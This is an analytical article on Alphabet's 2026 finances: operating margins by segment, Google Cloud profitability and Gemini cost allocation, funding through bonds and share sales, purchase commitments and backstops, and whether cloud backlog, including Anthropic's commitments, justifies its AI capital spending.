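Depreciation, stock pay and other costs all rose faster than revenue, and together they took about 3 points off the margin. Depreciation accounted for 1.1 points, or roughly a third. Traffic acquisition costs fell as a share of revenue, mainly because Google Cloud is growing fastest and pays almost none. That offset more than half of the 3 points, so the margin fell by 1.3 points.

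Depreciation explains even less of why the margin stopped improving. Depreciation rose to 5.9% of revenue in the first half of 2026, from 5.1% a year earlier, yet the operating margin widened by 1.9 points. Pay and the other remaining costs fell by 1.1 points as a share of revenue in that half, then rose by 2.0 points in the third quarter. Faster growth in depreciation accounts for only about a quarter of a point of the change in the margin's trend.

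Pay is the largest measurable part of those remaining costs. In the first half, pay within research, marketing and administration costs rose by $6.7 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for all depreciation. Ashkenazi attributed much of the increase in research spending to AI talent.

Alphabet gives no amounts for energy or for the hardware in the TPU systems it sells. In its filing, it attributes the second-quarter rise in cost of revenue to depreciation, inventory costs, payments for content, and other costs of running data centers, including energy, in that order. If the order reflects size, TPU hardware added more to costs than energy did. It probably added even more in the third quarter, when TPU sales grew.

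A full quarter of the $5.8 billion short-term lease would have cost nearly $1.5 billion, or 1.1% of revenue, as much as the entire increase in depreciation. Alphabet hasn't said what the lease is for, but third-party capacity would make sense. The effect would be smaller if the lease started later and larger if its term were shorter.

### Slower Search growth and more AI research

Alphabet's operating income by business shows where the margin fell. Other Bets are its smaller companies, such as the robotaxi service Waymo. Alphabet-level activities are costs that Alphabet does not charge to any business, mainly shared AI research. The third-quarter figure for these activities is what remains after subtracting the other rows. The Other Bets loss used in that calculation comes from Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026).

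| Operating income, $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 40.6 | 39.5 | 39.2 |
| Google Cloud | 6.6 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| Other Bets | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Alphabet-level activities | −5.4 | −5.8 | −7.7 |
| **Total** | **39.7** | **40.8** | **40.6** |
| Google Services margin | 45.3% | 41.8% | 40.7% |
| Google Cloud margin | 32.9% | 35.6% | 36.2% |

The total for the third quarter differs slightly from the sum of its parts because of rounding.

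Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, earned less each quarter even though its revenue rose. From the second quarter to the third, its revenue rose by $1.8 billion and its costs by $2.1 billion.

Slower growth in Search may have lowered Alphabet's margin nearly as much as the rise in depreciation did. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, after 19% and 17% in the previous two, and analysts had expected 15%, according to Gerut. If it had grown 17% again, revenue would have been about $2.8 billion higher. Google pays about a fifth of its advertising revenue to partners. If the rest of the extra revenue had all become profit, Alphabet's margin without the fines would have been 33.6% instead of 32.6%. This estimate is on the high side because more advertising business brings some other costs.

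Some of the slowdown reflects a harder comparison, which Ashkenazi had warned about in July, because Search growth had picked up in the third quarter of 2025. But clicks on ads grew by only 8%, down from 13% in the first half, while the average price per click rose 4%, about as fast as before. Xinhua reports that Pichai said search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Every query uses computing power, whether or not the user clicks on an ad. If queries keep growing faster than clicks, Google will need to lower the cost of each response to protect its margin.

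Alphabet-level costs rose by $1.9 billion from the second quarter to the third. As a share of revenue, they rose by 1.2 percentage points, more than half of the 2.2-point fall in the reported margin. Digital Markets Act fines might account for as much as $1.0 billion of the cost increase, because Alphabet charges some fines at this level and others to Google Services. Even if they account for the full $1.0 billion, shared costs would have grown by about 15% in three months.

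### Why Google Cloud's margin rose

Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 20.7% in the second quarter of 2025 to 35.6% a year later, then to 36.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Depreciation, part of which is charged to Cloud, rose quickly throughout this period.

Google Cloud's operating margin rose mostly because its pay costs grew more slowly than its revenue. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, revenue grew 82% and pay costs grew 26%. A cloud company does not need twice as many engineers and salespeople to sell twice as much computing.

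| Share of Google Cloud revenue | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 40.5% | 32.2% | 28.0% | about 24% |
| All other costs | 38.8% | 34.9% | 36.4% | about 40% |
| **Operating margin** | **20.7%** | **32.9%** | **35.6%** | **36.2%** |

Of the nearly 15-point rise in Cloud's operating margin between the second quarters, 12.5 points came from pay falling as a share of revenue. The other 2.3 points came from all other costs, including data centers, energy and TPU hardware, which grew by 71%, less than revenue. Cloud therefore became somewhat more efficient in its use of infrastructure. The computing shortage probably helped, because Google can sell the capacity of new servers immediately and has little reason to offer discounts.

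The third-quarter split between pay and other costs is an estimate that assumes pay rose by $0.5 billion from the previous quarter, as it had the quarter before. If so, other costs rose from $9.0 billion to $12.2 billion in three months, or 35%, while revenue grew 24%. This conclusion depends little on the exact figure for pay, which would have had to grow 21% in one quarter for other costs to grow no faster than revenue.

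Cloud can't keep saving as much on pay. If revenue again grew 82% in a year and pay grew 26%, pay would fall from 28.0% of revenue to 19.4%, a saving of 8.6 percentage points instead of 12.5. Infrastructure costs will gradually come to affect Cloud's margin more than pay does.

### Who bears the cost of Gemini

Google Cloud sells access to the Gemini models, but Alphabet records most of the cost of developing them, including researchers' pay and computing costs, under Alphabet-level activities. The cost of running the models for Cloud's customers is a Cloud expense. Depreciation on a TPU therefore reduces Cloud's profit while the chip serves a Cloud customer, but not while it trains a new Gemini model.

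This makes Cloud look more profitable than it would if it paid a share of Gemini's full cost. The size of the difference depends on the share, and no share is obviously correct. The table shows the effect of three possible shares, treating all Alphabet-level costs as AI research. This overstates the effect because those costs also include corporate expenses, philanthropy and some fines.

| Share of Alphabet-level costs charged to Cloud | Cloud margin, Q2 2025 | Cloud margin, Q3 2026 |
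|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 20.7% | 36.2% |
| In proportion to revenue (14%, then 24%) | 17.2% | 30.2% |
| Half | 8.4% | 23.8% |
| All | −4.0% | 11.3% |

A half share is plausible because Ashkenazi reportedly expected Cloud customers to receive just over half of Google's machine-learning computing in 2026. But Search, YouTube and the Gemini app depend on the same models, so charging everything to Cloud would overstate its costs.

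There is a good argument for Alphabet's method. Google would have to develop Gemini for Search even if it had no cloud business, and one more Cloud customer does not make training more expensive. If Pichai is deciding whether to sell more cloud services, the reported margin is more useful than one that includes a share of past training costs. But 36.2% is too high for an investor asking whether AI as a whole earns back what Alphabet spends on it. A company that sold only AI models would have to cover their development from those sales.

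Cloud's margin rose by 13 to 15 points between the two quarters under every method in the table. The choice of method does not affect Alphabet's overall margin, because that margin includes all the costs wherever they are recorded.

### Third-party capacity, Wiz and TPU sales

In July, Ashkenazi told analysts to expect "modest margin pressure" at Cloud from third-party capacity and named the Wiz integration as another burden on the 2026 margin (Alphabet (2026)). Cloud's margin rose by another 0.6 points. Investors had worried that it had peaked, according to an S&P Global analyst whom Gerut quotes.

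Cloud's margin still seems to have come under pressure. It had risen by 2.7 points in the previous quarter, but Cloud turned 39% of its added revenue into operating income between the second and third quarters, down from 47% between the first and second. Together with the estimated jump in costs other than pay, this suggests that savings on pay hid a considerable increase in the cost of computing.

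The share of that increase that came from third-party capacity is harder to estimate because the same category includes TPU hardware, energy and depreciation on new servers, and Alphabet doesn't report any of these costs separately for Cloud. Wiz probably played a minor part in the slowdown, since Alphabet bought it in March and the second quarter already included it in full. One of its lasting costs is the amortization of acquired technology and customer relationships. Alphabet's intangible assets grew by $7.8 billion in the first half. If all of that came from Wiz and Alphabet amortizes it over eight years, it costs Cloud about $0.2 billion a quarter, or 0.8% of its third-quarter revenue.

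TPU sales could have moved the margin either way, and Ashkenazi has declined to disclose what they earn. Suppose that they brought in $3 billion in the third quarter. If Google kept 20% of that as profit, the rest of Cloud must have had a margin of 38.0%, and the sales pulled the average down. If Google kept 50%, the rest of Cloud earned only 34.7%, less than it had in the second quarter. (Both percentages and the $3 billion are invented.)

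Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, argued in October that a TPU system gives customers much more than a chip because it combines hardware with system software, storage and networking. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, quotes him as saying that this provides "significant added value". That would support a higher price than for the hardware alone, but investors can learn little from it about the profit. Profit on TPU systems will matter more in 2027, when Google expects to deliver most of the systems it has sold.

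### The revenue growth needed to hold the margin steady

A margin stays the same when revenue and total costs grow at the same rate. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's costs excluding the fines were $86.0 billion, made up of $8.4 billion in depreciation and $77.6 billion in other costs.

Suppose that depreciation grows by 49% over the next year, as it did over the last, and that other costs grow by 20%. Depreciation then adds $4.1 billion to quarterly costs and everything else adds $15.5 billion. The total increase of $19.6 billion is 22.8% of $86.0 billion, so revenue also has to grow by 22.8%. The same calculation for other growth rates gives these results:

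| Growth in all other costs | Depreciation grows 49% | Depreciation grows 60% | Depreciation grows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 22.8% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
| 25% | 27.3% | 28.4% | 30.4% |

Costs other than depreciation grew by 25% over the past year. If they do so again while depreciation grows by 49%, Alphabet's revenue will have to grow by 27.3% to keep its operating margin constant, up from 25% over the past year.

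The 60% column is closest to what the earlier estimates imply for 2027, when depreciation would rise from about $30 billion to $48 billion even if capex stayed level. If revenue grew 25%, Alphabet would have to limit growth in other costs to about 21% to keep its margin. That looks difficult while it is hiring AI researchers, using more third-party capacity and delivering TPU systems. The TPU deliveries will also raise revenue, but they will raise the margin only if their own margin exceeds the company average of about 33%.

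Over the next year, controlling other costs matters far more for the operating margin than how fast depreciation grows. If depreciation growth is ten percentage points higher, revenue growth must be one point higher to keep the margin steady. The same increase in the growth of other costs would require nine points. Depreciation will matter more if it keeps growing faster than other costs, because it will make up a larger share of the total.

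If capex stays level, depreciation will be $92.5 billion in 2029, according to the earlier estimate. Alphabet's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $510 billion a year. If revenue grows by 20% a year, depreciation will equal about 10.5% of revenue in 2029, up from 6.6% now. To keep the share at 6.6%, revenue would have to grow by about 40% a year and reach $1.4 trillion.

Alphabet can protect its margin without revenue growth of 40% a year, which is very unlikely, if it saves four points of revenue elsewhere. The shift from advertising toward Cloud reduced traffic acquisition costs by 1.7 points of revenue in the past year. Three more years of reductions that size would more than cover the increase in depreciation, provided that pay, energy and rented computing stop growing faster than revenue, as they did in the third quarter.

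## How Alphabet paid for the shortfall and what else it has promised to pay

In July, Ashkenazi said Alphabet funds its investments first with cash from its businesses, then with debt, and then by selling new shares. The amounts rank in the same order. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet had $84.9 billion of operating cash flow, $51.0 billion of net borrowing and $49.6 billion from share sales. In the third quarter, operating cash flow was $42.3 billion, and Rijo reports that the company also sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares.

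Debt and share sales therefore brought in about $140 billion over nine months, while free cash flow for the same period was minus $4.8 billion. The cash flow statement in Alphabet's second-quarter filing shows how the company used its cash in the first half.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 |
| Borrowing, minus repayments | 51.0 |
| New common stock | 30.5 |
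| New preferred stock | 19.1 |
| Stakes in subsidiaries sold to outsiders | 3.8 |
| **Total money in** | **189.2** |
| Capex | 80.6 |
| Acquisitions and stakes in private companies | 54.1 |
| Payments connected with stock awards | 12.1 |
| Dividends | 5.2 |
| Other | 2.2 |
| Added to cash and marketable securities | 35.0 |
| **Total money out** | **189.2** |

Without the acquisitions and the stakes in private companies, Alphabet would have needed only about $11 billion from lenders and shareholders. It raised most of the rest to buy companies and to build up reserves before its capital spending rose further.

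### Borrowing in six currencies

Alphabet's long-term debt more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion in June. The notes sold in the third quarter would bring it to about $127 billion, not counting changes in exchange rates.

*Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* (Saran, 2026) gives the company's starting debt as $16 billion. The same figure is also quoted for mid-2025, but it looks too low for that date. Notes from 2016 and 2020 that are still outstanding account for $11 billion, and Alphabet borrowed $13 billion more than it repaid in the first half of 2025. Total debt that June must therefore have been at least $24 billion, though some of it may have been short-term.

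These are the notes Alphabet issued in the first half of 2026. The dollar values use June exchange rates.

| Currency | Value, $ billion | Average interest rate | Average time to maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 20.0 | 4.80% | 15 years |
| Euro | 10.2 | 3.90% | 13 years |
| Sterling | 7.3 | 5.31% | 31 years |
| Canadian dollar | 6.0 | 4.35% | 15 years |
| Swiss franc | 3.8 | 1.06% | 10 years |
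| Japanese yen | 3.6 | 2.65% | 8 years |

The debt has an average interest rate of about 4.2% and an average maturity of about 16 years. One of the sterling notes is due in 2126. Alphabet therefore won't have to refinance much of this debt soon, but it will still owe most of the money when the servers it is buying now reach the end of their six-year useful lives.

Interest is still small relative to Alphabet's operating income. The company recorded $1.3 billion of interest expense in the second quarter, up from $0.3 billion a year earlier, which probably includes much of the $0.6 billion in interest and costs from the PriceRunner ruling. At an average rate of 4%, interest on its June debt would be about $4 billion a year. Including the third-quarter notes at an assumed 4.5%, the total would be $5.3 billion, or about 3% of annual operating income. Alphabet also earned $1.4 billion of interest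 on its cash and bonds in the second quarter, slightly more than its interest expense.

### What the June share program has brought in

Gerut writes that Alphabet "raised $84.8 billion in equity in June". That overstates what it received, because the figure includes $40 billion of shares that Alphabet had permission to sell but hadn't sold.

| Part of the program | Maximum or final size, $ billion | Received by June 30, $ billion |
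|---|---|---|
| Common stock sold to the public | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Common stock sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| At-the-market sales | 40.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **89.6** | **49.6** |

The total differs slightly from the sum of its parts because of rounding. It is also about $5 billion higher than Gerut's total, probably because the underwriters, the banks that sold the stock, used an option to buy extra shares after the announcement. Such options are often 15% of an offering. Subtracting Berkshire's purchase and the at-the-market sales leaves $34.8 billion, and 15% of that is $5.2 billion.

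In an at-the-market program, a company sells new shares gradually through brokers at the current market price, instead of all at once at a fixed price. Alphabet intends to use the proceeds mainly for the taxes it pays when employees receive stock. If it sells about as many new shares as it withholds from employees for those taxes, it recovers the cash, but its share count rises.

The $12.4 billion of shares sold in the third quarter probably came from this program, since Alphabet had completed the other sales in June. If so, Alphabet could still sell another $27.6 billion of shares, and the whole program had raised $62.0 billion by the end of September.

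The preferred stock pays a fixed dividend of 6.25% a year, like a bond, but Alphabet never has to repay it in cash. In May 2029 each preferred share, issued at $1,000, automatically turns into common stock. The number of common shares depends on their price at the time. The table compares one preferred share from the series linked to Class A stock with $1,000 of Class A stock bought at the June offering price of about $355.

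| Class A price in May 2029 | Common shares received | Value of those shares | Value of $1,000 of stock bought in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 2.816 | $845 | $845 |
| $400 | 2.500 | $1,000 | $1,126 |
| $500 | 2.252 | $1,126 | $1,408 |

Holders of the preferred shares bear the full loss if the share price falls and give up part of the gain if it rises. In return, they collect about $184 in dividends per preferred share over almost three years, far more than the common stock pays. The dividends cost Alphabet $1.2 billion a year. Alphabet also spent $1.0 billion on options that should offset some of the dilution on conversion if the share price rises, up to a price of roughly $530.

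The June sales will cause little dilution. Alphabet sold about 86 million common shares, and the preferred stock will convert into another 44 to 54 million, for a total of a little over 1% of the shares outstanding in March.

### Buybacks and dividends

The halt in buybacks matters more to shareholders than the new shares do. Alphabet has bought back no stock this year, though its board has authorized another $69.5 billion of buybacks and management could resume them at any time.

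In the first half of 2025, Alphabet paid shareholders $33.3 billion through buybacks and dividends. In the first half of 2026, it paid them $5.2 billion and raised $49.6 billion by selling stock. The net difference between the two periods is $77.6 billion, almost twice the $41.0 billion increase in capex.

The timing has worked out well for long-term shareholders so far. Alphabet bought back 164 million shares in the first half of 2025 at an average of about $174 each. In June 2026 it sold the 86 million shares at about twice that price, raising more than it had spent on those buybacks.

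Alphabet still pays a dividend on its common stock. In April it raised the dividend by 5% to $0.22 a share per quarter, which costs about $2.7 billion a quarter. Stopping the dividend would have covered nearly half of the second-quarter deficit and about 30% of the third-quarter one. A company short of money would probably have stopped it before selling shares.

### Solvency and who bears the cost

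At the end of June, Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, but $87.1 billion of that was shares in other companies, including $80.0 billion of the restricted SpaceX stock. The remaining $155.4 billion in cash and bonds exceeded its debt by about $55 billion. That surplus was $72 billion at the end of 2025, so it shrank by $17 billion even though Alphabet had sold almost $50 billion of stock.

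Free cash flow of minus $20 billion a quarter would be near the bottom of the more realistic range for the fourth quarter. At that rate, and with about $9 billion more a quarter going to dividends and payments connected with stock awards, the June reserves would last a little over five quarters without new borrowing, acquisitions or share sales. Alphabet also had an unused program to borrow up to $25 billion through commercial paper, which is short-term debt sold to investors.

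Alphabet has had little trouble finding the money, though Lango, the analyst whom Gerut quotes, calls this a "how do we pay for it" problem. I think the question is who bears the cost, not whether Alphabet is solvent. Lenders receive fixed interest, and shareholders keep whatever the data centers earn beyond that or take the first losses if they earn too little. Selling stock at a fair price doesn't by itself make existing shareholders poorer, because they own a smaller part of a company with more cash. They lose if Alphabet invests that cash badly.

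That judgment depends on Google's businesses continuing to produce about $180 billion of operating cash flow a year. It also depends on how freely Alphabet could cut spending if they produced less, which its contracts affect more than its debt does.

### Obligations outside capex

According to Rijo, the third-quarter report lists three kinds of future obligations: $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that have not started, and $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) divides the $98.5 billion into the three parts shown here.

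| Obligation, $ billion | June 2026 | September 2026 | When Alphabet pays | Does it become capex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 | Mostly by 2030 | Much of it |
| Leases not yet started | 85.2 | 130.5 | Over 1 to 26 years from the start of each lease | Generally not |
| Signed data center backstops | 43.8 | 48.0 | If a tenant defaults | No |
| Backstops promised but not signed | 24.1 | 27.7 | If signed and a tenant then defaults | No |
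| Guarantees, mainly for power equipment | 7.6 | 22.8 | If the other party fails to pay | Generally not |

The September figures add up to $1.15 trillion, but the sum has little meaning because it combines orders that Alphabet expects to pay for with rent spread over decades and guarantees that may never cost it anything.

By the end of June, Alphabet had also agreed to provide up to $20.0 billion to a private company if that company reaches certain operational and financial milestones by 2030. Those payments would be investments, so they would also be excluded from free cash flow.

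### Purchase commitments

Purchase commitments are contracts for goods and services that Alphabet has not yet received. Most of the money is for long-term agreements that reserve suppliers' production capacity for technical infrastructure and inventory. The rest includes ordinary purchase orders, energy, and licenses for video and other content.

The total value of these contracts rose by nearly $500 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026). At the end of 2025, the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Alphabet's accounts listed only $7.7 billion of fixed long-term commitments, all for content. In June, the corresponding figure was $707.0 billion.

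Of the $811.0 billion total in June, $200.7 billion was short-term, which normally means due within a year. Alphabet expects to generally complete the supply and content contracts by the end of 2030, but some energy contracts run until 2054. If it paid the remaining $610.3 billion evenly from mid-2027 through 2030, it would pay about $174 billion a year. The September total is higher, so the yearly amount has probably risen too.

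Adding these commitments to the capex forecast would count some spending twice. If Google orders a $60,000 server for 2027, the server is a purchase commitment now and becomes capex when Google pays for it. In June, Alphabet still planned to spend $114–124 billion on capex in the second half of 2026, much of which was presumably already part of the $200.7 billion.

The $924.4 billion in commitments includes payments for electricity, content and parts for the TPU systems that Google sells. These payments will reduce operating cash flow rather than add to capex. Alphabet does not publish the split, so outsiders cannot derive a capex forecast from the total.

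The commitments make future capex harder to cut. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of June's short-term commitments were for capex. Alphabet would then have contracted for $160 billion of capex over the next twelve months, and its capex would have stayed far above the 2025 level even if it had stopped ordering in June. It might delay deliveries or renegotiate, but suppliers who have built factories for Google's orders will want compensation.

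Alphabet has a good reason to accept this risk. It is short of computing capacity, and without reserved production it might have to wait longer or pay more for chips and memory. But reserving production means it can no longer count on restoring free cash flow quickly by ending its expansion.

### Leases that have not started

Alphabet has committed to pay $130.5 billion in rent on leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure. The leases start between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Until a lease starts, Alphabet does not record the rent as a liability on its balance sheet. As of June, Alphabet had only $24.2 billion left to pay on leases already running, so rent is about to become a much larger cost.

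If the new leases lasted 15 years on average, the rent would be about $8.7 billion a year. Alphabet would record a liability of about $90 billion when the leases start, which is the value of those payments discounted at 5% a year.

These payments won't count as capex under Alphabet's definition. Rent on operating leases will reduce free cash flow, but most of the rent on finance leases won't. Alphabet treats its leases with some specialized data center companies as finance leases, so free cash flow could understate the annual cost of the new sites.

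### Guarantees for other companies' sites

A backstop is a promise to pay somebody else's bill if they fail to. Data center developers borrow money to build, and their lenders want to be sure the tenant can pay rent for ten years or more. Many AI companies are too young or unprofitable to provide that assurance. Sean argues that a backstop from Alphabet lets the developer borrow more cheaply because the lender relies on Alphabet's credit instead of the tenant's.

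Suppose an AI company rents a data center for $100 million a year for 15 years, and Alphabet guarantees the rent. Alphabet's maximum exposure starts at $1.5 billion and falls to $1.0 billion after five years of payments. If the tenant fails at that point, Alphabet has to pay the rent but can use the building itself or sublet it. If it sublets for $70 million a year, it loses $30 million a year, or $300 million over the rest of the lease.

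The $48.0 billion of signed backstops is therefore the most Alphabet could have to pay, and is much more than it is likely to lose. In June, Alphabet valued its liability for these contracts at $0.8 billion, or 1.9% of the maximum exposure. At the end of 2025, the liability was 0.4% of a maximum of $16.9 billion. The higher percentage could mean that the newer tenants are riskier, but the values come from models that rely partly on Alphabet's own estimates.

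Another $27.7 billion of backstops is pending final agreements. Of this, $10.0 billion is for Crux AI, which Sean identifies as Google's joint venture with Blackstone. Google sells to Crux, owns part of it and will guarantee some of its bills, so it could lose money on all three if Crux fails.

The remaining $22.8 billion in guarantees mainly helps energy companies order equipment with long delivery times for projects that will supply Alphabet with power. If Alphabet has to pay, it may receive some of the equipment. The guarantees in place in June were due to expire by September, but the total tripled over the summer, so Alphabet must have extended them or issued new ones.

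The guarantees cost little while computing capacity is scarce, because Google could use an abandoned data center itself or quickly find another tenant. If demand for AI fell sharply, several tenants could default at once. Google would then have less use for their buildings and would struggle to sublet them, while still having to meet its own purchase commitments.

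## Whether demand justifies the spending

Alphabet's management argues that customers want more computing than Google can supply, that many have already signed contracts for it, and that new data centers will earn attractive returns. On the July call, Ashkenazi said the investment behind the cash deficit would let the company "capitalize on the AI opportunity". If management is right, a period of negative free cash flow is worth accepting, but there is much better evidence for the shortage than for the returns.

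### Demand for cloud computing

Google Cloud's growth has accelerated in every quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Cloud revenue, $ billion | Change on a year earlier | Cloud backlog at the end, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 20.0 | +63% | 460 |
| Q2 2026 | 24.8 | +82% | 514 |
| Q3 2026 | 30.7 | +103% | 561 |

Analysts had expected only 64% growth in the second quarter (Sophia and Cai, 2026, *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat*). Pichai said in July that existing customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. Customers would not exceed their commitments if they had just reserved computing in case they needed it.

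TPU system sales raised Cloud's third-quarter growth rate, but growth was probably strong even without them. If they brought in $3 billion, the hypothetical amount used earlier to illustrate margins, the rest of Cloud grew by about 83%, slightly faster than all of Cloud grew in the second quarter.

A shortage shows that demand exceeds supply at today's prices, but not how much customers will want, or what they will pay, once Google and its competitors have finished the data centers they are building now. Contracts are better evidence of future demand and prices than current sales are.

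### What the backlog contains

Backlog is contracted revenue that Alphabet has yet to recognize. Rijo reports a company-wide backlog of $567.7 billion for September, compared with $519.5 billion in June. Cloud's backlog rose 9% over the same period, from $514 billion to $561 billion. It had been $106 billion in June 2025, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* (2026).

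Alphabet (2026) excludes cancellable contracts from the total, which makes it firmer than a sales forecast. The growth is slightly overstated, though, because in the first quarter of 2026 the company began including contracts of one year or less.

In June, Alphabet expected to recognize just over half of the backlog as revenue within 24 months. By September the share had risen to just over 55%, according to NetEase. That is about $309 billion of Cloud revenue, or $154 billion a year, 26% more than Cloud's current annual rate. New contracts and use beyond the committed amounts would add to that revenue. The amount due after 24 months has stayed at about $250 billion, so nearly all of the backlog's growth over the summer was in revenue due within 24 months.

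Google has to deliver the computing before it can recognize the revenue. If its data centers open late, the backlog stays high and revenue arrives later, so a large backlog partly reflects how far construction has fallen behind.

The contracts are also shorter than the lives of some of the assets they help pay for. A five-year contract ends before Google has fully depreciated a new server, and long before the building around it wears out. Google will have to find more business for the assets' remaining years at whatever prices apply then.

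### How much depends on Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Gemini, is Google Cloud's largest known customer. Figures for its commitment differ widely. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic Commits $200 Billion to Google's Cloud and Chips* (2026) repeated a report by The Information that Anthropic would spend $200 billion over five years, more than 40% of the backlog at the time. That figure came from one unnamed person.

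The other figure comes from the filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. If all of that is in Cloud's backlog, it makes up about 22% of the total. Some of the difference between the two figures could be optional purchases, or computing that Anthropic obtains through Broadcom, Google's chip partner. The filing is the better source, but it gives a minimum, so the true share could be higher.

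The minimum payments still depend on Anthropic having the money. It has also committed $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which brings its total commitments to $276.2 billion. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that computing and infrastructure cost 55% of that, or about $9 billion.

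If Anthropic paid the $276.2 billion evenly over five years, it would pay about $55 billion a year. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, it would need about $100 billion in annual revenue, three times its pace in the first half of 2026. That would be hard to reach, but Anthropic has been growing very fast. A year earlier, computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue.

Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic, a young company, has a firm obligation to Google under their contract, but its ability to meet that obligation depends on uncertain demand from many software users.

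### Customers that Alphabet partly owns

Alphabet also holds shares in Anthropic and has agreed to provide it with more money. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google also has an option to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares at the listing price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). That purchase would reduce the amount Anthropic can draw from a separate financing facility.

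When a supplier funds its customer, the customer's orders are weaker evidence of independent demand. Suppose Google invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on Google Cloud, and providing the computing costs Google $6 billion in cash. Cloud reports $10 billion of revenue, and Alphabet's free cash flow, which excludes the investment, rises by $4 billion. But Alphabet has $6 billion less cash than before, and owns shares whose value depends on the AI company's success.

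Such ties also concentrate risk. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google could lose future revenue from its largest known customer while its stake in the company lost value. The revenue targets might let Google withhold some funding, which would protect its cash but leave Anthropic with less money to pay its bills.

Crux AI, the joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, raises the same problem on a smaller scale, with a $16.8 billion contract that makes up 3% of Alphabet's backlog. Crux presumably intends to sell computing to others, so the contract reflects the demand its owners expect and may not be backed by existing customer orders.

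Alphabet has a good reply to most of this. Even if Anthropic received the full $30 billion and spent all of it on Google's services, that would cover only a quarter of its minimum commitment, and the rest would have to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue comfortably exceeded its computing bill in the first half of 2026, so somebody other than Google is paying for Claude. Anthropic also buys from Google's competitors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Zinner found that some of its suppliers also own shares in it or lend to it.

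Most of the backlog comes from customers other than these two companies. Without Anthropic's minimum and the Crux contract, Cloud's backlog would be about $423 billion. Counting Anthropic at the reported $200 billion instead of its minimum would leave about $344 billion. S&P Global (2025) reported that the entire Cloud backlog was $155 billion at the end of September 2025, so on either figure the backlog from other customers has at least doubled in a year.

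Other large AI developers may account for much of the remainder, but Alphabet doesn't publish its biggest customers' shares. Pichai said in July that nearly 500 Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens over the past year. That shows broad use but gives little indication of how the dollars are divided among customers.

Oracle's experience shows how quickly opinions of a backlog can change. Its shares soared in September 2025 when it reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue, largely from AI companies, including a commitment from OpenAI worth $60 billion a year. By December, S&P Global wrote that skepticism had emerged. Alphabet is less exposed because its advertising profits are large, but its contracts carry a similar risk.

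### What $200 billion has to earn

Alphabet's management said in October that it expected the return on invested capital over the whole investment cycle to be well above the cost of capital, according to 网易. Return on invested capital is a business's yearly operating profit, usually after tax, divided by the money put into it. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders require. Alphabet has published neither figure.

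Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked in July how Pichai's view of the size and timing of the return had changed in a year. Pichai said the company had become more bullish, but gave no amount or date. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo then asked about returns on 2027 investments, since components are getting more expensive. Pichai said Google's prices reflect the higher costs. Google can pass on those costs while customers are competing for scarce capacity, but doing so would become much harder if supply caught up with demand.

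To earn a 10% pre-tax return on $200 billion of spending, Alphabet would need $20 billion a year in operating profit from the new assets. Depreciation would be about $25.3 billion a year once everything is in service, so the assets' revenue would have to exceed their running costs by $45.3 billion a year. If energy, pay and other running costs took an assumed 40% of revenue, the assets would need to bring in about $76 billion a year.

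| Return on original cost, before tax | Operating profit after depreciation, $ billion | Operating profit before depreciation, $ billion | Revenue needed, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16 | 41.3 | 69 |
| 10% | 20 | 45.3 | 76 |
| 15% | 30 | 55.3 | 92 |

If servers last only four years, depreciation rises by $10 billion a year and each revenue figure by about $17 billion.

Requiring a profit of 10% of the original cost every year is stricter than it looks, because Alphabet recovers its money gradually and has less invested each year. To earn 10% a year only on the money still invested, Alphabet would need about $13 billion of profit a year at first, instead of $20 billion, if cash receipts were level over the assets' lives. This assumes the assets start earning as soon as Alphabet pays for them. The delays described earlier would raise the required profit.

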